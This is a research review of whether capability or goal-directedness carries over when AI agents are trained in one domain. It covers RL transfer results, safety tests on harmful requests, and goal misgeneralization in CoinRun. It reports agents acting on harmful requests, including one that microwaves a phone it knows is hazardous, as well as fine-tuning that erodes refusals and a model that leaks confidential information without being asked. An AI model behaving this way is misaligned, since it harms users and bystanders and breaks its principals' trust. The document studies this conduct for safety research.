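Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but one can still measure whether a train has accelerated. Everitt and colleagues define the agent as the model without any scaffold, the goal as the one in the prompt, and success as a height in centimetres. Under those definitions, a rise from 0.5 to 0.82 after software training would be a real change in how the agent behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method could in theory avoid some of the problems they raise. They don't object to such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

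The objection has more force when researchers compare domains, because each domain needs its own frame. If they describe the goal loosely for the conference and strictly for software, the agent may appear to carry most of its goal-directedness from software to the conference. Including the scaffold in the agent for one domain but not the other would also distort the result. The transfer share cancels out units, but it can't correct for these choices. Claims about which property spreads further or in a larger share are therefore the most vulnerable to the objection. A claim about timing is somewhat safer, because researchers can keep one frame for the conference throughout training and watch when each score starts to rise. This requires both tests to be able to detect small changes.

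## How far capability carries over to new environments

Success rates depend on both capability and goal-directedness, but they are still the best evidence of how far capability carries over. If training in one domain made an agent much more competent in another, the agent should succeed there more often, unless the training also made it stop trying.

### One environment at a time

Xi and colleagues used RL to train two small language models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each agent trained in one of five text-based environments and then attempted tasks in all five. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items from Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it finds and moves objects on a grid. Scores run from 0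 to 100 and are averaged over eight attempts at each task. The table shows the 7B model's gains.

| Trained in | Gain there | Average gain in the other four | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 | 8% |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 | 40% |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 | 14% |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 | 5% |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 | −15% |
| Average | +41.46 | +3.44 | 8% |

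The agents gained 15 to 65 points in the environments where they trained and an average of 3.44 points in other environments, so about 8% of the gain carried over. For the 3B model, about 7% carried over. If the software agent's capability carried over at this rate, a 40-point gain in software would add about 3 points in event planning.

The 8% figure is only a rough guide because the shares for single environments vary so much. SearchQA has the highest share, mainly because the agent trained on it improved so little at SearchQA itself. Still, the gains elsewhere were small for every training environment, and in 5 of the 20 combinations the score fell.

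### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

Transfer was far stronger when the environment stayed the same. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the original 7B model did on them. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. On average across the five environments, training only on easy tasks raised its scores by 34.3 points on easy test tasks and 39.7 on hard ones.

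The model had more room to improve on the hard tasks, where its average score before training was about 23, compared with 58 on the easy tasks. But greater difficulty didn't stop the agents from using what they had learned. The main obstacles seem to have been the unfamiliar knowledge, observations and commands in new environments.

Training also let the agents finish tasks in fewer turns. After practising on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model averaged 4.19 turns per task, down from 10.76. Finishing sooner doesn't make an agent less persistent, so the number of actions it takes is a poor measure of goal-directedness on tasks it can do.

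### What the agents could reuse

Searching is the clearest example of a reusable skill. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18 points. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. The trained model searched for the key details and picked the right item from the results. Yet training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points. The distance between two environments is the same in both directions, so distance alone could not predict both results.

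How much agents gained depended as much on the new environment as on their training. Agents that had trained elsewhere gained an average of 10.6 points in BabyAI and 4.2 in TextCraft, but lost 0.1 in SearchQA and 1.4 in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft require little background knowledge, while SearchQA and ALFWorld reject invalid commands and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens." This explanation is incomplete, because they classify TextCraft and ALFWorld the same way, as strict about commands, giving no intermediate rewards and requiring no world knowledge.

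The worst result was on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. If so, the same should have happened to the 3B model, but its WebShop score rose after BabyAI training, from 15.30 to 28.36.

The 7B agent's loss was also reversible. After further RL in WebShop, it scored 83.60, close to the 86.50 of the agent trained only there. Perhaps it had kept much of its shopping ability and lost only the ability to enter valid commands. If so, it would still count as capable under Shah and colleagues' tuning test, but a full training run is too much tuning to show whether it had kept that ability.

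### Persistence or a loop?

Xi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the agents' failures into eight types. In every environment, more than 10% of failures came from agents that became confident in an answer and stopped checking it. In WebShop, contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among those trained elsewhere. Stopping checks too soon looks like a lapse in goal-directedness, while contradicting or forgetting earlier steps looks more like a lack of capability. But the categories only describe what went wrong, not whether an agent could have done better with the abilities it had.

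In one case, an agent trained in ALFWorld seemed to try hard but fail on a SearchQA question. It kept issuing almost identical searches and getting the same results. An agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but then made its searches more specific and found the answer.

The first agent may have been persistent but unskilled, or it may have been stuck in a loop, repeating a search because the same words were already in its context. Xi and colleagues chose this case to illustrate why SearchQA is difficult, and they compared the agent only with the one trained in SearchQA. Without the original model's attempt at the same question, we can't tell whether ALFWorld training made the agent more persistent.

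### When other skills get worse

Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in others. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so in one set of experiments they first trained it to imitate examples. RL in a single environment then raised success there by an average of 36.3 percentage points. Success fell in all 12 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, by about 4 points on average, which gives a transfer share of −12%.

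Part of this loss was forgetting, as RL eroded skills the model had only just learned from the examples, which covered every environment except Sokoban. Imitation also seems to have weakened the model's hold on skills that the examples didn't cover. After RL in ALFWorld, its success rate at Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.8%, while a version that had skipped imitation improved from 12.5% to 14.0%.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that when models are trained to imitate long written reasoning, their scores in other domains may drop and then recover as training continues, so a test early in training can underestimate transfer. Liu and colleagues' longer RL runs, however, showed little sign of a recovery. Doubling the training in Sokoban raised the Sokoban gain from 35.7 to 68.4 points, but success fell further in two of the other three environments. Longer training in SciWorld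 lowered success further in all three of the others.

#### Rich observations and long plans

Training in Sokoban and SciWorld did the least damage to other skills. Both environments give the agent long observations and require many steps. WebShop also gives long observations, but its tasks are shorter, and ALFWorld gives the shortest observations of the four. Liu and colleagues conclude that rich observations and heavy planning demands both help preserve performance elsewhere. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit these results equally well.

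They tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations in about half of the training attempts. Success in other environments was higher with these details in 11 of 15 comparisons. For example, training on WebShop with the added details raised the model's success rate on ALFWorld from 21.9% to 25.8%, while training without them lowered it to 17.0%. They didn't run a similar test of planning, because changing how much planning a task needs usually means changing the task.

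#### Reasoning before acting

Agents generally did much better in new environments when they wrote out their reasoning before each action. In the experiments without the imitation stage, an agent that skipped this reasoning improved slightly more on ALFWorld, gaining 51.2 points against 47.2. But it then succeeded at only 0.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.2% for the agent that reasoned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first agent had learned shortcuts that worked only in ALFWorld. In a few comparisons, mostly on Sokoban, agents that skipped the reasoning did better.

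The agents without reasoning lacked it in both training and testing, so the experiment can't show at which stage it mattered. Reasoning may have helped the other agents learn skills that work more widely during training, or it may simply have let them, during testing, apply skills they already had.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics training produced a much larger transfer share. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. Its average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8. On four other reasoning tests, covering science, coding, planning and medicine, its average rose from 30.2 to 51.0, a gain about 80% as large as the one in mathematics. (The paper prints 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.) On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, its average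 rose from 45.7 to 53.2, or 29% of the mathematics gain.

Most of the 80% came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test, the share falls to about 36%. The questions were multiple-choice, so a score as low as 10.7 suggests the original model often failed to give a usable answer.

Even 36% is far above the 8% for Xi and colleagues' agents, but the two experiments differed in their starting models and their tests. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been through pretraining, so RL could improve its scores on many tests just by teaching it to work through a question and finish with an answer. Xi and colleagues started with models already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their agents also had to cope with unfamiliar commands and observations, whereas a medical question has much the same form as a mathematical one.

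The method of training affected transfer too. Another copy of the model was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same mathematics problems. It scored almost as well in mathematics (49.8), but its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell from 45.7 to 21.1. In the 2026 version of the paper, Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, as in RL. Those attempts are close to what the model would already write, so learning from them changes its existing behavior less.

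### More environments and larger models

Companies' leading models are trained across many environments and are much larger than the models in these experiments, but size alone may not make much difference. In Xi and colleagues' study, the 7B model's transfer share was only slightly higher than the 3B model's. Huan and colleagues used their own transfer index, which for other reasoning was 94%, 10% and 60% in SimpleRL models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. In *EnvScaler* (2026), however, larger models gained more from RL, while smaller ones learned strategies that worked poorly in unseen environments.

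The number of environments seems to matter more, though a second one adds little. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in two environments in succession, its average gain in the remaining three was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, with the biggest jumps between 10 and 500. Half of the gain came from one web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from adding environments, but its last step added only 10, compared with 25 in the step before.

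*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that training in a range of environments should help because it rewards an agent for adapting to new rules, while extra tasks in one environment reward it for doing well under a single set of rules. This fits Xi and colleagues' contrast between difficulty and environment. The argument also suggests that an agent with broad training might learn an unfamiliar booking system faster, even if it had never planned an event.

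#### Is coding practice enough?

Two reports on very large models seem to disagree about how far training on coding carries over to other environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes RL on 4,417 automatically generated tasks in 1,827 environments. One task was to plan a three-day trip with restrictions on hotels, restaurants and spending. This training improved results on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments the model hadn't trained in. RL on only coding and search did not improve results on those benchmarks.

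By contrast, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that RL in about 120,000 coding environments also improved a 309-billion-parameter model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two companies used different models, training data and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. MiMo's developers still trained separate specialist models for search, coding, tool use and mathematics, then used them all to teach a single model, partly because improving one skill can make others worse.

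#### Shares at larger scale

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives results on five outside benchmarks for a model with 122 billion parameters from Surge AI's office-work experiment. The model gained an average of 5.4 points on these benchmarks and 17.5 points on office tasks held back from training, so the outside gain was roughly 31% of the office gain. On the two software benchmarks, which are furthest from office work, the average gain was 4.3 points, or roughly 25% of the office gain.

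These shares are much higher than 8%, but the test had only 40 held-out office tasks, so the 17.5-point gain represents seven more successes. Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain, also used some of the same tools as the training tasks.

The reward makes it harder to tell whether the gains reflect capability. When an attempt met fewer than half of a task's requirements, the model could still earn up to 0.40 out of 1 for making several tool calls, using a variety of tools and ending normally. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged the model to start and finish tasks, which could partly explain why its score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5%. Its gains in finance and shopping are harder to explain that way, because it was already succeeding at some of those tasks. Counting attempts and successes separately, as some tests of harmful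 requests do, would make it easier to distinguish greater capability from a greater tendency to start and finish tasks.

Surge AI later trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, report gains of 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside benchmarks. The model improved with two scaffolds it hadn't used in training. It also completed 5 of 20 projects far longer than its training tasks, up from 1. The results show that capability can carry over to new tools and longer tasks, but all six benchmarks involve code or command-line work, so the results don't show whether it carries over to a domain like event planning.

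The failures before training help explain the gains. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge and that training taught it "a way of finishing work". A strong model that often comes close may therefore gain a lot from working slightly more carefully. Xi and colleagues' 7B model was much less capable to begin with, and an unfamiliar set of commands could hinder it even on tasks it could sometimes do.

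For these reasons, 8% is probably too low for a frontier model that moves between kinds of computer work. A better figure would be hard to get because outsiders rarely know which domains such a model was trained in. An agent trained on thousands of tasks like the three-day trip might book conference hotels very well, but its success would be little evidence of what it had learned from software. A firm's private booking system would be a better test, if the developers could show they had left it out of training.

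## Whether readiness to act outruns the ability to succeed

Some safety tests give agents harmful requests, such as posting a false story, and count attempts and successes separately. The unsafe action rate is the share of requests on which an agent takes at least one prohibited action. The harmful completion rate is the share it completes. If agents became readier to act without becoming more competent, their unsafe action rate should rise while their harmful completion rate barely changes.

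Harmful requests are an awkward test of goal-directedness because developers train models to refuse them. An agent that refuses may be able to do the task and may persist well at other work. Still, these tests show how often an agent starts a task it doesn't finish, which a success rate doesn't show.

### Harmless skills and harmful requests

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents receive better instructions. The instructions were "skills", short written procedures that each have a purpose, a few numbered steps and a check that the job is done. One gives the steps for downloading a campaign image, editing it and posting it on Instagram. A language model wrote the skills from records of agents succeeding at harmless tasks. For each new request, a search program picked the three most relevant skills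 and added them to the agent's prompt. No skill had a harmful aim, and the researchers did not train the models further.

Five fairly small models, including Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, attempted household jobs for a simulated robot, tasks using online tools, and longer computer tasks such as changing server settings. The researchers wrote up 316 pairs of requests, each with a harmless request and a related harmful one. The table shows results averaged over the 15 combinations of model and task set.

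| | Without skills | With skills | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on harmless requests | 53.7% | 64.0% | +10.3 |
| Unsafe action rate | 43.1% | 53.4% | +10.3 |
| Harmful completion rate | 25.3% | 31.4% | +6.1 |

Agents completed about 59% of the harmful tasks they acted on, both with and without skills. Out of 100 harmful requests, agents without skills acted on about 43 and completed 25. With skills, they acted on 53 and completed 31. Unsafe actions rose by more points than completions, but this doesn't show that readiness outran ability, because agents already started more harmful tasks than they finished. If the skills had mainly made agents readier to act, the share of tasks completed should have fallen.

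Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs, and their counts match Qwen3-30B's scores. Of 151 harmful requests that the model had handled safely without skills, 50 led to unsafe actions once it had them. It finished the harmful task in 26 of those 50 runs (52%), compared with 62% of the tasks it had acted on without skills. With only 50 runs, that difference could easily be chance.

An agent may also leave a task unfinished by choice, even if it was able to finish. If it wrote a defamatory post and then decided against publishing it, the attempt would count as unsafe and incomplete.

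One case does look like a change in disposition. Someone asks the household robot to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognizes the hazard and refuses. With skills, it recognizes the hazard again but puts the phone in the microwave and turns it on anyway. It probably didn't need a written procedure to work out how.

### Do instructions make agents readier to act in general?

If reading any procedure made agents readier to act, irrelevant skills should have had almost as much effect as relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the matched skills with random ones from the same collection, or with neutral descriptive text of the same length. The table shows the unsafe action rates, averaged over the five models.

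| | No added text | Neutral text | Random skills | Matched skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 55.2% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% |
| Online tools | 24.7% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 30.9% |
| Computer tasks | 49.5% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 43.1% | 39.1% | 43.4% | 53.4% |

Compared with neutral text, random skills raised the average by 4.3 points and matched skills by 14.3, so irrelevant procedures account for at most 30% of the gain from matched skills. The true share may be lower, because agents with random skills did almost the same as agents with no added text. Neutral text seems to have distracted agents or made them more cautious, while random skills seem not to have done so.

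In the household tasks, random skills raised the rate about 8 points above the no-text level, perhaps because some of them were relevant. A procedure for slicing one object, for example, starts with a "find" command that many other household jobs also need. In the online tasks, where a procedure for posting an image is little help with an unrelated job, random skills lowered the rate by about 6 points. Agents acted more when the instructions were usable, which suggests readiness depended on competence.

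Tests that removed parts of the skills support the same conclusion. For Qwen3-30B, deleting the numbered steps from matched skills lowered the unsafe action rate by 19.4 points in the household tasks, 13.9 in the online tasks and 7.7 in the computer tasks. Deleting the descriptions but keeping the steps had mixed effects.

But know-how may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also gave the model records of successful runs in place of the skills written from them. The records contained the same commands, yet the model's unsafe action rate was 6 to 16 points lower than with skills. Unlike a record, a skill tells the agent what to do, so part of the effect may come from the model following instructions. The skills were also tidier and more general than the records, which could have made the same know-how easier to use.

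In another experiment, a language model rewrote the skills up to 100 times, keeping only revisions that improved results on harmless tasks. From the first version to the last, success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, the unsafe action rate by 4.9 and the harmful completion rate by 5.4. Agents attempted more harmful tasks, but completions rose at least as much as attempts.

All of this evidence concerns agents reading new instructions, not agents carrying over what they learned in training. It shows that readiness and ability can rise together when an agent gets help with a task, but not whether training an agent on software tasks would make it more persistent at planning a conference.

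### Fine-tuning on harmless tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models only on demonstrations of harmless web browsing or coding, and tested them before and after. For web browsing, they built seven mock sites, including a shop that sells illegal goods as well as groceries, and gave the agents 63 harmful tasks.

Fine-tuning on web tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on harmless browsing from 2.4% to 22.4%. It also raised the model's harmful completion rate from 23.8% to 61.9% and cut its refusal rate from 31.75% to 7.94%. The paper's figures for the fine-tuned model aren't entirely consistent. One experiment had a harmful completion rate of 76.2% and no refusals, while another had rates of 63.3% and 6.1%. By any of these figures, the model completed far more harmful tasks after fine-tuning.

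The 38-point rise in harmful completion and the 20-point rise in success are weak evidence that the model became willing to act much faster than it became competent, because the two tests differ greatly in difficulty. The harmless tasks involve complicated sites and many steps, while two-thirds of the harmful tasks need only one or two steps and none needs more than four. On harmless tasks set on the mock sites, the fine-tuned model completed 73.5%, compared with 63.3% of the harmful tasks in the same experiment. The researchers don't report its completion rate on those harmless tasks before fine-tuning, so the two gains can't be compared fairly.

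Separating refusals from failures gives a clearer picture. The table converts the main results for the three web agents into numbers of harmful tasks.

| | Refused | Neither refused nor completed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 20 | 28 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 5 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4-9B, before | 2 | 44 | 17 |
| GLM-4-9B, after | 3 | 26 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 2 | 52 | 9 |
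| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 8 | 19 | 36 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen completed four times as many harmful tasks as before, an increase of 27, even though it also refused slightly more of them (six). A drop in refusals therefore can't explain the extra completions. Among the harmful tasks Qwen didn't refuse, the share it completed rose from 15% to 65%. The same share rose from 28% to 57% for GLM and from 35% to 67% for Llama.

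The drop in refusals matters more for Llama, but it still explains less than half of the 38-point rise in its overall rate. If Llama had refused less but kept its old completion rate on the tasks it didn't refuse, its overall rate would have risen by about 8 points. Using the new completion rate instead, the drop in refusals accounts for about 16 points. The rest of the rise comes from completing more of the tasks it didn't refuse.

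This improvement probably reflects skill more than persistence, since a two-step task gives a model few chances to give up. The fine-tuning data also used the same commands as the test, such as clicking on a numbered element of the page. A model that had been writing invalid commands could do much better just by learning the format.

The coding results are similar. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini refused almost as many harmful coding requests as before (37.0%, down from 40.1%), but its harmful completion rate rose from 30.1% to 42.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, and its harmful completion rate rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. Both models also improved a lot on harmless tasks.

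The fall in Llama's refusals was an easily reversed change in disposition. When Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned web agent begin each reply with a sentence about helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones, it refused 79.4% of the harmful tasks. They also trained a probe to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity. In the fine-tuned agent, the probe still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools", so the agent could apparently still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

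### From one domain to another

Hahm and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the same kinds of work, so their results provide little evidence about behavior far from the training data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) used a test much further from the training data.

Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent doing ordinary jobs with tools, such as collecting students' quiz answers and writing a report. Dixit then tested the model on a scenario from an Anthropic test set, in which an agent can leak confidential information to serve an implied goal. The original model leaked in 4.6% of 1,000 runs, while the model trained on harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 15.5%.

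Greater skill is an unlikely explanation for this. Leaking information takes little technical ability, and training didn't change the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The result is therefore better evidence that a disposition can spread than anything in the studies by Zhang et al. or Hahm et al.

But the disposition may have been a trait the model picked up from whichever model wrote its training data, rather than goal-directedness. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the harmless records for the same jobs, the leaking rate was only 11.0%. With ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, it was 7.3%. If practice with tools alone made a model readier to act, these three sets of records should have had more similar effects.

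Records that had once included harmful actions had a larger effect. Dixit had Gemini write some in which the agent did things like lowering another program's priority, then delete those steps. Training on the cleaned records raised leaking to 24.6%, almost as high as training on the originals did (24.9%). Something in the remaining steps seems to have passed on the tendency, though Dixit couldn't identify what.

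The effect was also narrow. Training on harmless records did not increase blackmail, which stayed below 1%, and none of the fine-tuned models schemed in separate tests. Dixit tested one model with one version of the leaking prompt, so different wording might have given a different rate. The study also did not measure how well the model could pursue the implied goal, so it can't show whether readiness spread faster than capability.

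#### Office work and coding

Surge AI's office-work experiment also tested transfer across domains, using only harmless tasks. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain in software to goal-directed execution, but they acknowledge that broader changes in persistence, exploration or instruction-following could explain part of it. The experiment also had no control group that received an equal amount of software training.

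Mehta and colleagues argue that the extra credit for calling tools and ending normally can't directly account for more careful goal-setting or testing, because training didn't reward either. That is a fair point, but they never trained a version without the extra credit. The trained model also got worse on the hallucination part of a function-calling benchmark. This may be because it had become too ready to act, but the decline was small and could have other causes.

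In the company's later coding experiment, the reward worked almost the other way. An attempt at a repository task earned nothing if it broke a working feature, however much it added. Mehta and colleagues found that the median attempt on the DeepSWE benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98 while success rose. An agent whose readiness to act had outrun its ability would be more likely to take extra steps and fail. The result suggests that, at least within coding, the reward affects which property grows faster.

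### Rival explanations

Rates of unsafe action and leaking can rise without any increase in goal-directedness. The model may have become less inclined to refuse, more obedient, or more skilled. The test may also have been so similar to the training that the result is weak evidence of transfer.

Eroded refusal explains part of Llama's change and probably part of Gemini's. It doesn't explain Qwen's web results or GPT-4o-mini's coding results. It can't explain Dixit's results by itself, since scores on broad safety tests fell by similar amounts after every kind of training, while leaking rates ranged from 7.3% to 24.9%. The agents in the experiment with written skills weren't fine-tuned, so their refusals can't have eroded this way, though the skills may have temporarily overridden them.

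Greater compliance is harder to rule out. Hahm and colleagues instructed their web agents to try their best not to reject the user's demands, and fine-tuning may have taught the models to follow that instruction more closely. Compliance would also fit the finding that procedures written as instructions led to more unsafe actions than records of the same work.

However, a compliant agent isn't necessarily goal-directed, since it may start whatever the user requests and stop at the first obstacle. Researchers could separate compliance from goal-directedness by giving agents harmless but difficult tasks that no model would refuse. If training had increased only compliance, the agents would start as many of these tasks as they did before training and give up just as easily. Compliance explains Dixit's result least well, because the model chose to leak in the scenario without the user asking it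 to.

Greater skill is the best single explanation for the results of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hahm and colleagues. Matched procedures had a much larger effect than random ones, the steps mattered more than the descriptions, and fine-tuned web agents finished far more of the harmful tasks that they didn't refuse. But neither experiment measured what the agents could have done at full effort, so an increase in persistence could also have contributed to the results.

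These two experiments are also limited because their tests resembled the training. Hahm and colleagues' agents misbehaved on the web, where they had practised, using familiar commands. Zhang and colleagues kept the test requests out of the skills but allowed the same general workflows to appear in both. A rise in readiness under those conditions might disappear in a less familiar domain. Dixit's scenario was much less familiar, and the amount of leaking depended heavily on who had written the training records.

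The evidence that readiness to act outruns the ability to succeed is weaker than the headline figures suggest. When researchers counted both attempts and completions, the two rose roughly in proportion. Nobody measured the corresponding capability in the cases where a disposition clearly spread to an unrelated setting.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would start with harmless requests and follow one model throughout its training. Researchers would train an agent with RL on software tasks, save copies of it at regular intervals, and test each copy on booking conference venues. They would build a private booking system, so that the agent could not have learned how to use it from pretraining or the software tasks.

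The job would have to be simple enough for researchers to calculate how well the agent could do it. For example, the agent might have to find the cheapest of 12 venues that seats 200 people, is free on the right dates and meets three other requirements. Some venues would reply late, and some would withdraw an offer. At each checkpoint, the researchers would apply Everitt and colleagues' method:

1. Test the component skills separately, such as reading one contract, comparing two quotes and entering a valid booking, with a prompt that urges the agent to do its best.
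2. Simulate the choices that an agent with those skills would make if it checked every venue and followed up every setback. The resulting score is the agent's capability ceiling.
3. Give the agent the whole job and record its actual score.
4. Calculate goal-directedness from the two scores.

The invented results below use a 100-point scale on which random choices score 0, so goal-directedness is the actual score divided by the ceiling.

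| Steps of software training | Capability ceiling | Actual score | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 50 | 36 | 0.72 |
| 1,600 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |

In this example, goal-directedness generalizes earlier, because it has risen after 100 steps while the ceiling hasn't moved. If the ceiling had risen first while goal-directedness stayed at 0.50, capability would have generalized earlier. If goal-directedness had increased in software but never in this domain, it would not have generalized here. The researchers would also need to measure both properties in software at each checkpoint, to confirm that training had changed them there and to calculate transfer shares. To measure how far each property generalizes, they would add domains with less and less in common with software.

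#### Controls

Comparisons with other copies of the model would help rule out the rival explanations. One copy could receive the same amount of training on ordinary conversations, which would show how much further training of any kind changes its behaviour. Another could train on programming questions that need only a single answer. If that copy became as persistent at booking venues as the model trained on long tasks, practice in long tasks wouldn't be the cause.

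The training reward should depend only on the result, with no credit for calling tools or finishing normally. Half of the test runs could include a manual for the booking system, to show whether the agent lacks knowledge or effort.

The researchers should include some impossible jobs, in which no venue meets the requirements. A goal-directed agent would check the options and report the problem, whereas an agent that is merely ready to act might book an unsuitable hall or invent a confirmation. The researchers should also record unnecessary actions, because an agent can be too persistent. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes "excessive self-verification" in a coding model that was still in training.

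A separate test could use harmful requests and record refusals, unsafe actions and completions for every run. Each harmful request would need a harmless counterpart of the same difficulty, tested before and after training. Researchers could then tell whether an agent completes more harmful tasks because it refuses less or because it has become better at that kind of task.

#### Detecting which comes first

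The timing comparison is fair only if the two tests are about equally sensitive. If the test of goal-directedness could detect a change of 2 points but the test of component skills only a change of 10, goal-directedness would seem to arrive first even if both rose together. To check this, researchers could briefly train a spare copy of the model on one component skill in the booking system and see how soon the change shows up in the ceiling. They could check the goal-directedness test in the same way, using prompts that encourage more or less effort.

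Small changes also take many runs to detect. If each run either succeeds or fails, an experiment needs about 1,600 independent runs at each of two checkpoints for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. Detecting a change in goal-directedness would take more runs, because the ceiling is also an estimate. Hahm and colleagues had 63 harmful web tasks for each model, enough to detect a change as large as Qwen's but not to tell which of two small changes came first. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times and use more than one model, since the two properties might develop in an unusual order in any single training run.

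None of these studies ran this experiment. Zhang and colleagues came closest in their work on rewriting skills. They measured success, unsafe actions and harmful completions after every ten rounds of revision, but they changed the agents' instructions instead of their training, kept to the same kinds of task, and did not estimate what the agents could do at full effort. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment and tested them in others, where about 8% of the gain carried over, but they measured success without estimating a capability ceiling. A team that still has checkpoints from a similar training run could do much of this experiment without training another model, by testing component skills and whole tasks at each checkpoint.

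## Which goal an agent pursues in a new domain

Even if software training makes the agent more persistent at booking venues, we couldn't tell from its score which goal it is pursuing, because several goals can lead to the same booking.

Researchers first demonstrated this problem in video games, where they could move the target and see where the agent went. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published experiments on the related question of whether values trained into a language model in one setting guide its behaviour in others.

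### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels automatically (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only points available. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

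The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could get to. The agent still made its way past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same result on every training level, so both earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

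Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped further. CoinRun's levels had varied from the start, which had made the agent skilful but had not corrected its goal. The agent also needed levels where going right was not the same as getting the coin.

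For the software agent, the equivalent would be tasks where closing the ticket doesn't help the user. For example, a customer might ask for a change that would delete their own data. The agent could close the ticket by making the change, or help the customer by asking about it first.

The 2% figure doesn't hold in every experiment, however. In another, the agent had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was at first always in the top right corner. The researchers gradually widened the area where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large, perhaps because the cheese was still near the corner and the wrong goal continued to earn a lot of reward.

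#### Which wrong goal?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues tested a similar explanation by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent whose goal was to reach the coin's old location should have stopped at the wall. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits a goal of "go right" better.

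The agent's network also included a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. So the critic and the part of the network that chose actions had learned different wrong targets. That looks more like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness than like a mind with one goal stored in a separate component.

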